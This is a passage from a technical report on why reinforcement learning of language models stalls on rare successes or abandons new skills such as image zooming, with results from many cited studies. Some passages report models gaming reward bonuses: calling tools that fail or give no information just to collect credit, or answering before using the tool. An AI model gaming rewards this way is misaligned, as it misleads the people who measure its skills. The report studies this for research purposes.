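All these measurements describe the neighbourhood of a pretrained model or the path of one run. To look for valleys between solutions, one could train several models with RLVR from the same starting point, changing only the random seed or the order of the problems, and measure the reward along the lines between their weights. No published study appears to have done this for separate RLVR runs of a reasoning model.

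The nearest equivalent is the comparison of ES with GRPO, which found no significant barrier between their solutions. It tested only three points between each pair of solutions, so it could have missed a narrow barrier. The GRPO solution was also so close to the original model that the line from the ES solution to the GRPO solution was nearly the same as the line from the ES solution to the original model.

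*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) covers a wider range of methods, but all of them learned from a fixed collection of responses rather than generating new ones. It measures how improbable the correct answer becomes along the line between two models' weights. An offline version of GRPO, ordinary fine-tuning and a method called RIFT appeared to share one basin, since the measure changed steadily between them. Between RIFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, it rose sharply beyond the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64. The paper calls this rise a barrier. But the answer is scored immediately after the question, which puts the DPO model at a disadvantage because it writes much longer solutions first, so the rise might reflect this difference in style rather than a loss of ability.

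Even a clean test that found no barrier would leave the main question open. A shared history makes a smooth line between two models more likely, as it does for robot policies from a single run. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out that models fine-tuned from the same parent differ only by a small final adjustment, so two RLVR runs from one base model would probably pass the test for this reason alone. The test would also compare only behaviours that training had reached, whereas the valley problem concerns better behaviours that neither run had found.

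## Training experiments in which success is too rare to learn from

A task has n choices in a row, each between one right and one wrong option. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the only reward is a 1 for getting all n right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, which is about one in a thousand for 10 choices and one in a million for 20. Like the six-digit code, this task has a plateau rather than a valley, because making any right choice more likely raises the return, but only by a tiny amount.

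Video games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, pose a similar problem. Researchers made progress on them with exploration bonuses, which reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that each new link of the chain brings some reward. Go-Explore, an algorithm that Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, stores promising states, returns to one of them and explores from there. In the 20-link chain, a learner that can return to its furthest point needs two tries per link on average, or about 40 in total. Novelty is a less useful guide for language models, because almost any long response is new.

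### Groups without a signal

With a success probability of 0.0001 and 16 rollouts per problem, the chance that a GRPO group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.16%. Every other group consists entirely of failures and gives no gradient. The table shows how quickly the signal disappears in a run with 48 problems per step, if the success rate stays constant:

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a success | Successes in 1,000 steps |
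|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 7,680 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 768 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 77 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.8 |

GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. A single correct rollout among 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, while each of the 15 failures has an advantage of about −0.26. In the two-action problem with the exact gradient, this weighting would speed up the early stages by a factor of about 3.9. But the average update is still proportional to the success rate, so the plateau remains. A run of this length gets dozens of successes in the second-to-last row of the table, but most likely one or none in the last row.

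### A puzzle family the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can get a language model off such a plateau. Part of their benchmark, DELTA, comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the robot's next stop, and another adds a colour at the end. The syntax and the puzzles were new, so no model could have memorised solutions during pretraining.

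The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, had a pass@128 of 0% on this family. If that means 128 failures on each of the 100 test problems, the true average success rate could be as high as about 0.02%, so the result doesn't prove that the model could never succeed.

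Sun and colleagues trained the model on 742 other HAS problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts for each. When the reward was 1 for a program that passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise, training made no progress. They then rewarded the share of test cases passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Finally, they trained the resulting model further with the original all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all their tests. The rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%, and the final model solved the whole test set.

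Sun and colleagues describe this jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. They call it grokking, a term for networks that suddenly generalise long after they have memorised their training data. The suddenness alone is weak evidence of a discovery. The exact-gradient learner with two actions also had a success rate below 1% for 99% of the time it took to climb from 0.01% to one half, although nothing special happened at the end. At a constant success rate of 0.01%, 450 steps of this training would include about 35 successes, and each success makes the next more likely. Partial credit may therefore have mattered mainly because it raised the success rate from far too low to barely high enough to learn from.

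Sun and colleagues saw the same long flat stretch followed by a jump when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and when they trained the original model on REGEX, another Manufactoria family. They saw it again when the task was to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The base model could already solve some of the easiest of these problems, so the all-or-nothing reward was enough from the start, and the success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised only separately. But its success rate stayed near zero on special cases with perfectly periodic motion, which needed a different kind of solution.

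Two techniques made the jump on HAS happen earlier. When a problem came up again, the first added as many as three earlier successful solutions to the rollouts, but the success rate then climbed more slowly. The second showed the model the test cases it had failed and let it continue, but this made training less stable, and the model often stuck to its wrong solution.

### When partial credit misleads

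Partial credit didn't work on a harder family, PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose modestly and then stalled, while the share of full solutions stayed at zero. A reward for passing some of the tests lets the learner improve gradually, but those improvements may not lead to a program that passes all of them.

For example, if rejection is the right answer in seven tests out of ten, a useless HAS program that rejects every tape scores 0.7 with partial credit. A half-finished pattern detector that wrongly accepts some tapes might score only 0.6. An all-or-nothing reward gives both programs 0, so the learner can drift from the first to the second. Partial credit penalises that step, which turns a plateau into a valley. GRPO makes the penalty severe because it divides each rollout's difference from the group's mean reward by the group's standard deviation. If 15 rollouts score 0.7 and one scores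 0.6, the worse one has an advantage of −3.9, the same size as the positive advantage of a lone success among 15 failures.

In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to program in Q, a terse language for financial databases. The model had already seen Q code in pretraining. The reward was proportional to the share of test cases passed, with a large bonus for passing all of them. After ordinary GRPO training, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q, but only 5.0% passed every test.

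Their remedy was to put two worked examples in front of some of the training problems. At the start, each problem had a 50% chance of coming with examples, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end of training. The final model had to work without them:

| Method | Valid code | Average share of tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Base model with examples | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
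| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with fading examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

The examples barely helped the untrained model, but a success rate of 0.4% is easily high enough for GRPO to learn from. The model trained with them wrote valid code less often than the one trained without them, but it solved five times as many problems. The rate of valid code was therefore a poor measure of how well a model had learned to solve problems in Q.

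Fading examples also improved GRPO's results for both 3-billion-parameter models that Agashe and colleagues tested, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points across five reasoning puzzles. The largest gain was on sorting words alphabetically, where one model improved from 53.3% to 75.7%. But with a different policy gradient algorithm, the examples made results worse on two of the five puzzles. On a task with matrix operations, success dropped from 8.7% to 1.7%. Agashe and colleagues conclude that the examples have to suit the task.

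### Rewards that depend on an eventual success

Some methods that seem to provide more feedback do not help when every attempt fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) demonstrated this with a simple search problem. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, where several branches lead out from a central node, and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the base model, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, never found the path during training.

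Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods, all of which ended with a success rate of zero:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by sampling several completions before and after it and comparing how often they succeed.
- Rewarding Progress does the same with completions from a second model, called the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for at least one success among N attempts.

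On a small graph with three branches of three nodes, which the base model solved about 20% of the time, all four worked.

VinePPO failed because it scores a step by the difference between two success rates, and here both were zero. Rewarding Progress had the same problem, so Prakash and Buvanesh gave it provers that could solve the large graph 65% or 85% of the time. At least half of the reasoning steps then received a non-zero score. The model still didn't learn the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers were too different from the model in training, so the model couldn't necessarily build on a step that helped a prover. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also tended to produce repeated text, because it puts very large negative weights on failures when almost every attempt fails.

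When no attempt has ever succeeded, a dense reward helps only if it measures something other than the chance of eventual success. DELTA uses such a reward, the share of test cases passed, because a program can pass some tests even if no attempt has ever passed them all.

Rewarding sets of attempts can work well once successes are rare rather than absent. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, trained models to maximise pass@k directly. If p is the success rate on a problem, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is

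$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Walder and Karkhanis train a model to maximize the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies the gradient for a problem with success rate p by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, the factor is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1% but only 0.06 at 50%, so training concentrates on the problems the model seldom solves. On easy puzzles from the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained in the ordinary way solved only 12% of the training puzzles at least once during the run. With k = 8 it solved 84%, and its success rate on new puzzles with a single attempt rose from 2.0% to 26.7%. With a bonus for randomness in its output instead, the model solved only 25% of the training puzzles. But if every attempt sampled for a problem fails, the method of Walder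 and Karkhanis gives them all a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

### Easier problems as a way up

Changing the training data did work on the large graph. When half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of five nodes, a model trained with plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large ones too. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs was already right about 65% of the time on the ten-by-ten graphs. Because the model uses the same parameters for both sizes, the skill it learned on the small graphs transferred to the large ones before it had received any reward on them.

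Not every kind of easier problem helped. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried graphs with two branches of five nodes and graphs with five branches of two nodes, and neither helped. With the two-branch graphs, the model often checked only two branches before it answered. With the five-branch graphs, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Such habits are hard to predict from the easy problems' difficulty alone. Mixing all three kinds of easier graph with the hard one did work, so researchers may not need to know beforehand which problems will help.

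Sun and colleagues found the same sensitivity in Manufactoria. They replaced partial credit with a curriculum that started with basic puzzles, moved to one of two intermediate families and ended with HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on REGEX, in which programs look for patterns in the tape, as in HAS. When it trained instead on COMPR, in which programs treat the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold, its success rate on HAS stayed low.

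Developers use curricula in much larger training runs to give models problems they can sometimes solve. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a training stage with 400 puzzle generators of adjustable difficulty. Before the stage began, they searched for the setting at which the model solved each generator's puzzles about half the time. During training, the difficulty went up a level when more than 70% of a group's 16 rollouts were correct, and down a level when none were. At a success rate of 50%, almost every group of 16 contains both successes and failures, compared with 15% of groups at a success rate of 1% or 99%. But some generators produced puzzles the model could rarely solve even at the lowest setting. Washbourne and colleagues didn't train a version without this stage, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

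### Knowing the parts but not the whole

A base model may fail because it lacks a skill the task requires, or because it has all the skills but never combines them. Qu (2026) separated these cases in *Primitives and Paths* with a task on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end. Operation G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied to 12345, F gives 23451, and G then gives 53451. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, and the model earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

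Qu first taught three small models both operations separately, until they performed each one almost perfectly. None of the three solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts each. Further versions of the models also studied 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems. Then every version went through the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows the success rate with a single attempt before and after, averaged over three runs:

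| Examples of mixed problems | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Mastering both parts was not enough for the two Qwen models, but it appeared to be enough for Gemma. According to its training logs, Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning. Its success rate may have been as low as one in about 21,000 attempts, but that was enough for it to start improving. Qu discovered this only after seeing the result, so it is an explanation rather than a successful prediction. It also suggests that a test score of zero is weak evidence about whether training will find any successes to reinforce.

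Another set of models learned only F as a separate operation and saw G only inside mixed examples. Models trained on 100 mixed examples never solved a mixed problem, before or after GRPO. Those trained on 300 succeeded in 0.1–0.5% of attempts before GRPO and 17–40% afterwards, even though they almost always failed when Qu tested them on G alone before GRPO. A model could therefore improve despite failing the test for one of the parts, as long as it sometimes solved the whole problem. For this reason, Qu doesn't claim that measuring the separate skills predicts the outcome of training better than measuring the rate of full success.

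### A lower bound from coverage

The experiments with small models agree with a theorem about how much a learner depends on its base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a learner that wants a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let π<sub>ref</sub> be the base model and π* the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any response y to any prompt x:

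$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. For example, if π* almost always gives a response that the base model gives once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million.

The theorem applies to policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

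where φ(x, y) is a list of d fixed features of the prompt and response, θ gives each feature a weight, and β is the strength of the penalty. This form covers a language model in which only the last layer changes. Suppose the learner may draw responses from the base model or from any policy of this form. Foster and colleagues prove that there are problems on which it must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

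$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}$$

With a weak penalty and many features, the second and third terms are so large that coverage sets the limit. For example, with β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, both terms exceed 70 billion.

The proof uses a problem in which one hidden response earns a high reward and the base model almost never produces it. The learner can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C<sub>cov</sub> attempts. It can also change the weights and sample from the resulting policy, but the response stays improbable unless the weights point almost exactly in the right direction, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

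The theorem sets a lower bound on how many responses the learner must generate, but not on how many it must score. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that draws many responses but scores only those whose features differ enough from those it has already seen. The number it has to score doesn't depend on coverage, and the number it has to draw is C<sub>cov</sub> times a polynomial factor, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. This saves a lot of work when people do the scoring. In RLVR a program does the scoring, and the lower bound applies to generation, which usually takes the most compute.

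Foster and colleagues also show how to avoid the bound. If the learner can restart from a partial response, and the best policy has a suitable token-level form, the computation needed depends on how well the base model covers each token instead of each whole response. In the chain of 20 choices, a random policy has a coverage coefficient of about a million for the whole sequence but two for each choice. Go-Explore benefits from the same difference when it returns to a promising state.

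The success with five-by-five graphs is consistent with the theorem. The hard problem in the proof has a single prompt, so there is no easier problem to learn from, and its features are fixed. Training a whole network on related problems, however, can change what the model is likely to produce on the hard one. The theorem shows that no algorithm can make up for poor coverage on every problem, but it doesn't establish how many real problems are like the one in the proof.

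### From synthetic tasks to frontier training

Synthetic tasks let researchers show things that would be very hard to show with ordinary maths or programming problems. Nobody had published solutions in DELTA's language, so its results can't come from memorised answers. Qu knew exactly which skills each problem required. Prakash and Buvanesh changed the data but not the model or algorithm, so the easier graphs must have caused the improvement. Together, the experiments show that a success rate of zero in a hundred or so attempts per problem needn't be permanent, and that standard algorithms can stay at zero when a different reward or mix of problems would let them improve.

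These experiments don't show how often frontier models succeed too rarely to learn. Their models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most runs trained on one narrow family of problems. A frontier model starts with a far wider range of skills and trains on a far wider range of tasks, so it is more likely to succeed occasionally at the start, or to find a useful stepping stone in its data. The result with mixed graphs suggests that such stepping stones can work even if nobody has identified them.

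Sun and colleagues point out, however, that a broad mixture dilutes the attempts at any particular hard problem. During the 450 flat steps on HAS, their model returned to each of the 742 problems about 29 times and made more than 460 attempts at each. The first reinforcement learning stage of ZAYA1-8B lasted 232 steps at 128 problems per step, enough to show the model about a third of its 84,604 problems once. A model trained this way can still learn a rare skill if many problems require it, but if only a few do, the model may never make the long series of attempts that preceded the jump in DELTA.

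Partial credit is also easier to give in synthetic tasks. A computer can run a program's test cases or check the intermediate strings in a digit puzzle. For a long proof or a research project, someone has to decide what counts as progress, and a plausible measure can be far from the real goal. For example, 89.1% of the Q programs were valid, but most of those were incorrect.

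## Training experiments in which a new skill lowers reward at first

In the previous section's experiments, models failed to learn because they almost never succeeded. A model can also lose a skill that it uses often and sometimes gets right, if it earns more reward without that skill. Each batch of rollouts then gives a clear gradient away from the skill. This is the closest thing to a fitness valley that researchers have seen in training language models.

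### A vision model that gave up zooming

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, worked with Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and video as well as text. They gave it two new operations, one that enlarges part of an image and one that picks out frames of a video. The model sees the result and continues its reasoning. This ought to help with small details, such as a line of print in a crowded infographic. But when the original model had only a description of the operations, it used them in 20% of its rollouts and got 23.2% of those right, compared with 49.5% when it reasoned in text alone. About 41% of the rollouts with an operation ran into an execution error. (The model chose when to use the operations, so harder questions may account for part of the gap.)

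Su and colleagues therefore began with ordinary fine-tuning on 7,500 worked examples, of which 5,500 used the operations. Some examples contained a deliberate mistake, such as a crop of the wrong area, followed by a correction. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model used the operations in about 55% of its rollouts at the start of this stage and in none after 240 steps.

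They call this a learning trap and give two causes. The model fails more often with the new operations than with text, so it receives more negative feedback when it tries them. Many training questions also don't require the operations, so the model can do well without mastering them.

Their remedy was to change the reward for a response y to a question x:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\alpha\,\max\big(H-\mathrm{RaPR}(x),\,0\big)\,\mathbf 1(y)+\beta\,\min\big(N-n(y),\,0\big)$$

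Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, **1**(y) is 1 if the response uses a visual operation and 0 otherwise, and n(y) is the number of operations it uses. RaPR(x), the "rate of pixel-space reasoning", is the share of rollouts for the question that use at least one operation. Su and colleagues set α to 0.5, H to 0.3, β to 0.05 and N to 1. If one rollout in a group of eight uses an operation, it gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09. If two do, each gets 0.025, and if three or more do, none gets a bonus. Each operation after the first lowers the response's reward by 0.05.

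With this reward, use of the operations fell for about 50 steps and then stayed level for about 150, while text alone still earned more. After about step 200, use rose to around 80% of rollouts. The bonus can't have kept use at that level, because the bonus stops at 30%.

Su and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one of its parts:

| Version | V* (fine detail) | TallyQA (counting) | MVBench (video) | InfographicVQA |
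|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 |
| No bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| No worked examples | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Worked examples without mistakes | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 |

The version without the bonus and the one without worked examples both got stuck reasoning in text alone, which left them only about 2.5 points below the full method on average.

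The version trained without examples of corrected mistakes did worse, although its use of the operations rose at first. More and more of its operations failed, and it ignored the error messages and answered from its initial view of the image. It was collecting the bonus without learning the skill. High use is therefore weak evidence that a model has crossed the valley. The full method's low failure rate and higher scores are better evidence.

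### A two-method model of the trap

The following small model is this report's own illustration and comes from none of the papers. A learner can solve a problem by an old method, which succeeds with a fixed probability c = 0.6, or by a new one. It chooses the new method with probability q and succeeds with it with probability s. Each of these depends on one parameter through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so that q = σ(a) and s = σ(k). The return and its slopes are

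$$J=(1-q)\,c+q\,s,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=q(1-q)(s-c),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial k}=q\,s(1-s)$$

The slope for a is negative while s is below c, so training makes the new method rarer. The slope for k is always positive, because practice improves the method, but this slope is proportional to q. The outcome depends on whether the learner gets good at the new method before it stops practising.

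For a learner that follows the exact gradient, a and k change at rates equal to their slopes. Dividing one rate by the other removes time from the problem, and rearranging gives

$$(1+e^{a})\,da=\left[(1-2c)+(1-c)\,e^{k}-c\,e^{-k}\right]dk$$

Integrating both sides shows that one quantity stays constant throughout training:

$$a+e^{a}-\left[(1-2c)\,k+(1-c)\,e^{k}+c\,e^{-k}\right]$$

Use of the new method is lowest at the moment when s reaches c, so the starting values determine how far it falls. If the learner begins by using the new method 20% of the time, the results are:

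| Initial success rate of the new method | Lowest use | Attempts per use at that point | Time until use is back at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 9 | 84 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 450 | 5,200 |
| 5% | 0.0005% | 200,000 | 2.4 million |

The exact-gradient learner always crosses the valley, because its use of the new method never quite reaches zero and the success rate keeps rising. A learner that relies on samples does not always cross it. If the method appears five times in a million attempts, a run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts each would contain about one use of it. The reward curve would look healthy, rising from 0.49 to 0.6 and then leveling off.

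Yet the surface has a route along which the return never falls, which agrees with the theorem about connected superlevel sets. If the learner kept using the new method 20% of the time while it practised, the return would rise steadily, and once s passed 0.6 the learner could switch over and gain more. The learner instead follows the slope to a plateau, where the route still exists but the gain along it is too small to detect. A true valley, like the one in the example of checking and revising, would appear if the learner could improve only by committing to the new method.

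A bonus b for each use of the new method changes the slope for a to q(1 − q)(s + b − c). If b is at least c − s at the start, the slope is never negative and the dip disappears. The bonus must be at least 0.3 for a method that starts at 30% and 0.55 for one that starts at 5%. A smaller bonus still helps, because use falls only until s reaches c − b. For the method that starts at 5%, a bonus of 0.3 raises the lowest use from 0.0005% to about 0.6%. However, a permanent bonus can make a learner keep a method that never becomes as good as the old one.

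The bonus in *Pixel Reasoner* avoids this because it switches off automatically. It also grows as use falls, so use should settle where the bonus balances the disadvantage. That would explain why use stayed level for 150 steps. For the model without worked examples, the largest bonus was about 0.09 and the initial gap in accuracy was 0.26, which may be why it fell into the trap. The comparison is rough, because GRPO can magnify a small bonus as well as a small penalty. If all eight rollouts for a question give wrong answers and only one uses an operation, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.6, however small the bonus.

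### An earlier case: self-correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had found a similar problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems, then to look for a mistake and rewrite the solution, without telling it whether its first answer was right. The model got 52.6% of the problems right on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

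Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt improved both attempts but did not increase the gain from the first to the second, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to get the first answer right and leave it alone. The second strategy is easier to learn for a model that starts out making its answers worse when it revises them.

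Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises any change in how the model makes its first one, so the model can gain only by revising better. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the rewards of the two attempts. The bonus is positive for a correction, negative for a spoiled answer and zero if nothing changes. Unlike a bonus for zooming, it pays for success with the skill, so a pointless revision earns nothing.

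The trained model got 60.0% of the problems right on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. The share of problems where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell to 1.4%, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose slightly, to 5.8%, so most of the improvement came from losing fewer right answers. The second attempt added 4.4 points, compared with 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus, so each part helped but neither was essential. A model trained only on single attempts reached 61.8%, so learning to self-correct raised final accuracy by 2.6 points.

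*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that SCoRe's reward quickly fell to zero with small Qwen and Llama models. The paper suggests that the pass-or-fail reward was the cause, and it reports more stable training when a revision earned credit for each additional test case it passed.

### When tool use rises and when it falls

In the two-method model, whether use of the new method rises or falls at first depends only on whether it already does better than the old one. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *PRIOR*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 examples each, most of which involved zooming or running Python code. The examples with tools had one tool call each in the first set, two or three in the second and at least four in the third. They then trained each copy for 32 GRPO updates on the same questions in the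 same order, rewarding only the final answer.

| Tool calls per example | Accuracy before RL, with tools | Accuracy before RL, without tools | Share of answers that use tools, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.3% | 59.7% | 68% → 75% |
| Two or three | 47.4% | 62.1% | 59% → 21% |
| Four or more | 43.5% | 63.5% | 51% → 5% |

Tool use rose in the one model whose performance barely dropped when it was given tools, and fell in the two whose performance dropped a lot. All three ended with 66–68% accuracy, so the final scores alone would not show the difference in tool use.

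Hu and colleagues suspect that the examples with many calls contained too little reasoning before each one. Reasoning averaged 623 tokens per call in the first set and 161 in the third. They repeated the training with the examples from the third set that had the most reasoning per call. Access to tools then raised final accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas previously it had lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Overall accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools, numbers of calls and lengths reached 68.4%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

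They also analyse an idealised learner whose rate of tool use, I, follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D)$$

where C and D are the success rates with and without tools. The direction of change follows the same rule as in the two-method model, but the trap is much shallower. C rises at the rate C(1 − C) however rarely the learner uses the tool, because the analysis gives every complete rollout its own probability and ignores sampling. If use starts at 20% and D at 60%, use falls only to 11% when C starts at 30%, and to 2% when C starts at 5%. It never recovers, because success without tools improves too and stays ahead. The extreme lows in the two-method model come from its assumption that a skill improves only as fast as the learner practises it.

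When a tool helps from the beginning, its use can grow without any bonus. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained models on the number puzzle Countdown, with and without a calculator. After fine-tuning on examples, the model with the calculator solved 35.8% of new puzzles and the one without it solved 26.4%. Reinforcement learning on final answers then increased calculator calls from below one per rollout to about one and raised the success rate to 56.6%. The model without a calculator reached 50.6% with the same amount of training.

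Models can even learn to use a tool too often. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could run code while it solved maths problems. Its average rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. When calls carry no penalty, training favours another call if it raises the chance of success even slightly. A penalty of 0.05 per call, applied to correct answers, cut the average on three benchmarks from 5.1 calls to 1.7 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

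Tool use sometimes collapses for reasons unrelated to a valley. Xu and Wang also tried GRPO on Countdown, and after about 30 steps both reward and calculator use collapsed, even though the calculator helped. They attribute this to noisy updates from groups with nearly uniform rewards. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small models that began to confuse the special markers around a tool call, which made their output invalid. In both cases the reward fell along with tool use, whereas in the learning trap the reward keeps rising while the skill disappears.

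### Whether there is higher ground

A model that abandons a tool has missed something only if it could have done better with it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found a case where that is doubtful. They started from Mini-o3, a vision model that already knew how to zoom, and trained it on questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes:

| Training | Accuracy | Rollouts that use the tool, start → end |
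|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 20% → 2% |
| Zooming forbidden | 58.1% | 0% → 0% |
| Bonus for correct answers that use the tool | 59.9% | 20% → 100% |
| Bonus for randomness | 62.9% | 20% → 3% |
| Bonus for randomness, zooming forbidden | 57.8% | 0% → 0% |

The bonus for tool use led the model to zoom constantly, with almost no benefit. A bonus modelled on the one in *Pixel Reasoner* showed the same trend. The best model hardly zoomed at all by the end, but it needed access to the tool during training. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool served as scaffolding, because looking at varied parts of the images early on taught the model something it kept after it stopped zooming.

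Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, cast further doubt on whether frequent tool calls mean that a model benefits from the tool. They trained two models with the same settings, except that one saw the enlarged image after each call and the other received only a line of text saying that the image had been skipped. The model that saw the images had stopped calling the tool by step 300. The other nearly stopped around step 200 but later called it in about 75% of its rollouts, although the calls gave it no useful information. A bonus for using tools can also produce calls that don't inform the answer. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with such a bonus often gave its answer first and used the tools afterwards.

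In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined what such training improves. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with the zoom tool, and its successor Qwen3-VL, which had some. They tested both models with and without the tool every 80 steps during 1,600 steps of training. The change in accuracy with the tool equals the change without it plus the change in the gap between the two accuracies. The change without the tool accounted for 70% of the total movement in Qwen2.5-VL and 78% in Qwen3-VL. Training without access to the tool produced almost the same tool-free accuracy.

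The two-method model of the trap holds c fixed at 0.6, but in these runs tool-free accuracy rose throughout, so the new skill had to catch up with an old method that was also improving. Ma and colleagues also separated the questions that the models got right only with the tool from those they got wrong only with it. As training went on, using the tool caused fewer errors, but the models got little better at using it to correct answers to questions they still couldn't answer without it. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more often, which increased both the corrections and the errors.

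A policy that earns more reward may still exist. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-VL still failed 370 questions, drawn from three benchmarks, that it couldn't answer without the tool when training began. It hadn't called the tool on 271 of them, and when two of the authors examined 100 of these, they judged that it should have done so in 82. On the 99 questions where it did call the tool, it enlarged the wrong area 52 times, and another 37 times it enlarged the right area but still gave the wrong answer. More frequent zooming might therefore raise reward only if the model also got better at choosing the right area and interpreting what it saw, much as checking helped only in combination with revising.

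## Sampling tests of whether training reaches beyond the base model

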